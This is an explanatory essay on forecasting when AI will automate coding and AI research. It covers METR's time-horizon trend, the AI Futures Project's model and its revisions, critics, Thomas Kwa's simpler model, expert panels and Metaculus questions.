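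One weak step in the argument is inferring that an AI system that outperforms people has an infinite horizon. People also fail more often at longer tasks. If people complete 10% of projects that take a century of work and an AI system completes 20%, the system outperforms people at that length, but its 50% horizon is shorter than a century. The argument works for a measure that compares AI systems with people at each length, but METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate.

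Unrecoverable errors are another problem. If the chance of such an error is constant, as in Toby Ord's account, even a system that makes only one in every million hours of work has a finite 50% horizon of about 693,000 hours, or nearly 350 working years. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly argued that even a "godlike superintelligence" is a finite system, whose horizon might pass 1,000 or 10,000 years without becoming infinite.

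Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist, objected that a superhuman system needs only a horizon longer than a human career. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, which is 12.7 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon. If each doubling takes four months, an ordinary exponential reaches that length in spring 2030, so a forecaster can expect early dates without believing in infinite horizons.

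A weaker version of the argument for acceleration still holds, because AI systems can learn to catch their own mistakes. Suppose a system makes one serious mistake every ten hours on average, and any mistake it misses ruins the task. If it catches 90% of these mistakes, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. The horizon rises to 693 hours if it catches 99%, and to 6,930 hours if it catches 99.9%. A system that quickly gets better at checking its work could therefore show accelerating horizons for a while, even if some errors always remain.

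How far the trend can be extrapolated depends on why AI systems fail long tasks. METR's long tasks take more steps than its short ones and are also harder. If the systems fail because they lack some skill, learning it might remove many failures at once. If they fail because small errors add up over many steps, developers have to keep reducing the error rate to lengthen the time horizon. METR's overall time horizon combines both kinds of failure.

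Even if growth must eventually become faster than exponential, the argument doesn't show when it will. Horizons could keep doubling every four months until they reach 125 years and only then start doubling faster, which would be too late to affect any of the dates in the first table.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, leaned against seeing the faster growth since 2024 as the start of this acceleration, because other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expects those to grow superexponentially. He thought a rapid increase in reinforcement learning was a better explanation, and expected growth to slow once companies could no longer increase it so quickly. He also feared that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build. Forecasters might then be unable to tell an exponential from a curve that is about to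 become vertical.

### How the AI Futures model works

The model first predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. Like METR's own forecast, it starts by extending the trend in horizons and choosing the horizon at which a system would count as an Automated Coder. It then uses that horizon to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, and projects when a company will have that much, rather than reading the date directly off the trend.

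This second step lets the AI Futures Project include causes that a fit against calendar time leaves out. Shortages of chips, energy, money or staff can slow the growth of effective compute, while AI systems that help with research can speed it up. Another parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", has the same role as $r$. It makes each doubling of the horizon easier or harder than the last, measured in effective compute, so its effect on the date also depends on how fast effective compute grows. The project then runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters.

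After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. When an AI system also matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, able to do all of a company's AI research. Further stages lead to superintelligence. Kokotajlo has less confidence in the model's estimates of how quickly these later stages follow than in its date for the Automated Coder, because he thinks the automation of AI research is very poorly understood and has received very little attention.

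Kokotajlo and his colleagues also explain why they rely on METR's trend despite its faults. They say that experts disagree and that most don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. The group also thinks benchmark trends are better evidence of the computing power AGI needs than comparisons with the brain. They think it is reasonable to extend METR's line for a few more years, but "wouldn't dream" of confidently extending it for thirty.

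### How much the assumptions move the date

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's own settings gave a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder. When he changed only the curve, from superexponential to purely exponential, the median became 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, it became 2030. He doubted that he should keep the other settings fixed, since someone who believes in an exponential probably also interprets long horizons differently and should choose another threshold.

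Varying the growth factor over a wider range changes the arrival date even more. According to Thomas Kwa of METR, it can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on the factor's true value.

The threshold is also a guess. Kokotajlo has asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. Those two thresholds are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

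Kwa doubts that such long horizons have a clear meaning. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can carry out a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or that it can do so alone. METR has no tasks in which an AI system interacts with a person, so its data can't show which reading is right.

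In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year. The group also shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The simple formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If that doubled every 5.5 months, it would take 68 months to reach three working years and 59 months to reach one. If it doubled every four months, it would reach one working year in 43 months. The lower threshold shortens the wait by nine months, and the faster rate shortens it by another sixteen. This calculation omits the acceleration and changes in effective compute that the model includes, but it shows that cutting the threshold by two-thirds, the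 more dramatic change, had the smaller effect.

The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but made both tails fatter, with a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050.

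### Critics and corrections

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal attacked the model behind the original scenario. One complaint was that *AI 2027* is a short story about the near future, but it came with research appendices and simulation code, and its website presented it as a forecast based on rigorous modelling. titotal advised readers to prefer plans that would still work under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast was mistaken.

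The AI Futures Project answers in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that it also uses other evidence. It argues that the alternative to modelling is relying on "vibes" alone, and that combining them with a model is better.

This is a fair defence of modelling in general, because writing assumptions down lets people find the faulty ones, as titotal and the forecasters themselves did. But it isn't a reason to give any particular model much weight, and the group's later revisions suggest that its first model deserved less than many readers gave it.

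The *AI 2027* model was about the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings, it predicted one in January 2027 on a superexponential curve or September 2028 on an exponential one. The model of December 2025 predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the nearly five-year difference from the superexponential version roughly as follows:

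| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI doing research before the milestone | 2 years later |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

The first row includes two errors. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would speed up research along the way. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. If a forecast can move by years because somebody found mistakes in it, the spread of its simulations understates the uncertainty. Lifland's adjustment for unknown mistakes is therefore sensible, though nobody can calculate its proper size.

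### Forecasts without time horizons

By August 2026, the group was looking for a replacement for the horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people strongly disagree about how superexponential the trend should be.

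They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the growth of uplift minus 1. Suppose engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over 1 doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 10. The excess has to grow from 0.5 to 9, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 25 months. The formula is the same as before and somebody still has to choose a threshold, but a tenfold speed-up is closer to what an employer cares about than a horizon of 2,000 hours.

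Uplift is hard to measure, though. Engineers can misjudge how much AI helps them, and controlled experiments are slow and expensive. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would much rather extrapolate uplift than horizons if there were a good study every six months, but those studies didn't exist.

Kwa built a simpler model that doesn't use horizons either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It predicts the share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do, using a logistic curve:

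$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v(\ln E - \ln E_{50})}},$$

where $E$ is effective compute, $E_{50}$ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ determines how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation.

Kwa guesses that $1/v$ is between 1.5 and 4.2. Under the formula, effective compute must then grow by a factor of about 1,000 to 240 million to go from 50% to 99% automation. He assumes that software initially becomes five times as efficient each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

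The full model also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029 and AI's help with research. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032. Kwa believes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

His model gives a date in the early 2030s without an infinite horizon or any assumption about what a three-year task is. But he describes its parameters as basically educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around, so its rough agreement with the AI Futures model isn't independent confirmation. He also couldn't test it against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

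### Five months ahead of the scenario

Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project also graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that real progress had been running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction were much closer to the scenario than research uplift, which was only 17% of what the group had predicted.

That assessment changed in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the estimated chance of an effect this large by November had been below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

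All of the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods give similar dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
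| Exponential extension of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extension of research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of these methods use METR's estimate for one company. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its contribution would be a speed-up of between 1.24-fold and 2.6-fold.

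Another problem with the February 2027 date is that it rests on a small and unusual group of simulations, with combinations of parameters that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. These were the only simulations left after the forecasters discarded every one that disagreed with the new evidence, which is a sound way to update a model. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. They call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

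The blogger Zvi reads the same report more cautiously. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi was also surprised that the report surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. Anyone who took that figure seriously at the time had less reason to change their forecast in November.

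### Panels and public forecasts

Some forecasts combine the judgement of many people, who can use any evidence they like. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

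Suppose an expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and places half of that probability before 2050. Assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, the expert's median date is 2050. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, so the median date is later.

The panel's definition also requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single difficult profession could delay its arrival by years. An Automated Coder needs to replace only the programmers at an AI company. Someone could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2029 and the panel's AGI in 2045, but she would have to believe that automated coding won't quickly lead to the automation of other occupations.

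Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The survey also took place about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel couldn't take it into account.

Metaculus publishes constantly updated median forecasts for two AGI questions. In July 2026, the median was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. Each question has detailed rules for deciding when the event has happened.

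To count as weakly general AI, a single system has to pass four tests. It must pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots. It must answer 90% of puzzles about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, in less than 100 hours of play.

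The rules for the first general AI system are stricter. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score high on MMLU, and solve programming problems of the kind companies use in job interviews. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. A forecaster who expects AI to master office work in 2028 but thinks robot hands will take until 2032 could therefore agree with both medians.

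Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved to a later date, although AI improved a great deal on both Epoch's index and METR's chart. If the forecasting question tracked only general capability, this progress should have moved the date earlier, unless forecasters had expected even more.

The rules may be one reason why it didn't. Companies have little commercial incentive to enter an old chatbot contest or to teach their best model an Atari game from 1984. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge could reject it however good it is at mathematics. The forecasters may think that AI already has most of the required abilities, but that nobody will run the tests and satisfy the rules soon.

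Some of the movement may also come from time passing. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035, which gives a median at the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without the event, nine equally likely years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2031, even though she has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. If a median moves later by less than the time that has passed, the event can still be getting closer.

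### Stating a forecast so that others can check it

The forecast "AGI will arrive in 2030" is too vague for anyone to learn from whether it comes true. Suppose a forecaster instead predicts when METR, or someone using its methods, will measure a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks. She gives a 20% chance that horizons keep doubling every 89 days, 45% that they double every four months, 20% that they double every seven months, and 15% that they level off first. Using the first table, she gets a 20% chance of reaching that horizon by November 2027, 65% by July 2028 and 85% by May 2030, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

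The percentages are her own judgement, and another forecaster can replace them without changing the rest. She could also turn each date into a range to allow for error in the starting horizon, or add a superexponential curve. If the best models still have horizons of about a week at the end of 2027, she will have to give much less weight to the faster rates.

To forecast automated coding, she must separately estimate what a system with a 2,000-hour horizon could do in practice. If she thinks there is an even chance that such a system could replace a company's programmers, she gives about a 33% chance that a system will reach that horizon and be able to replace them by July 2028. A colleague who accepts all her growth rates but requires a horizon of 125 years would give a 20% chance of reaching it by August 2029, 65% by November 2030 and 85% by June 2034. Since they disagree about the threshold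 rather than the curve, more horizon measurements alone won't settle their argument.

Stating probabilities also shows how wrong a forecast was. Kokotajlo's model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up that METR's estimate implied, so he and his colleagues could tell that either the estimate or the model was probably seriously wrong. If they had published only a median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, they could have moved it from the end of 2028 to 2027 and called the change a small correction.
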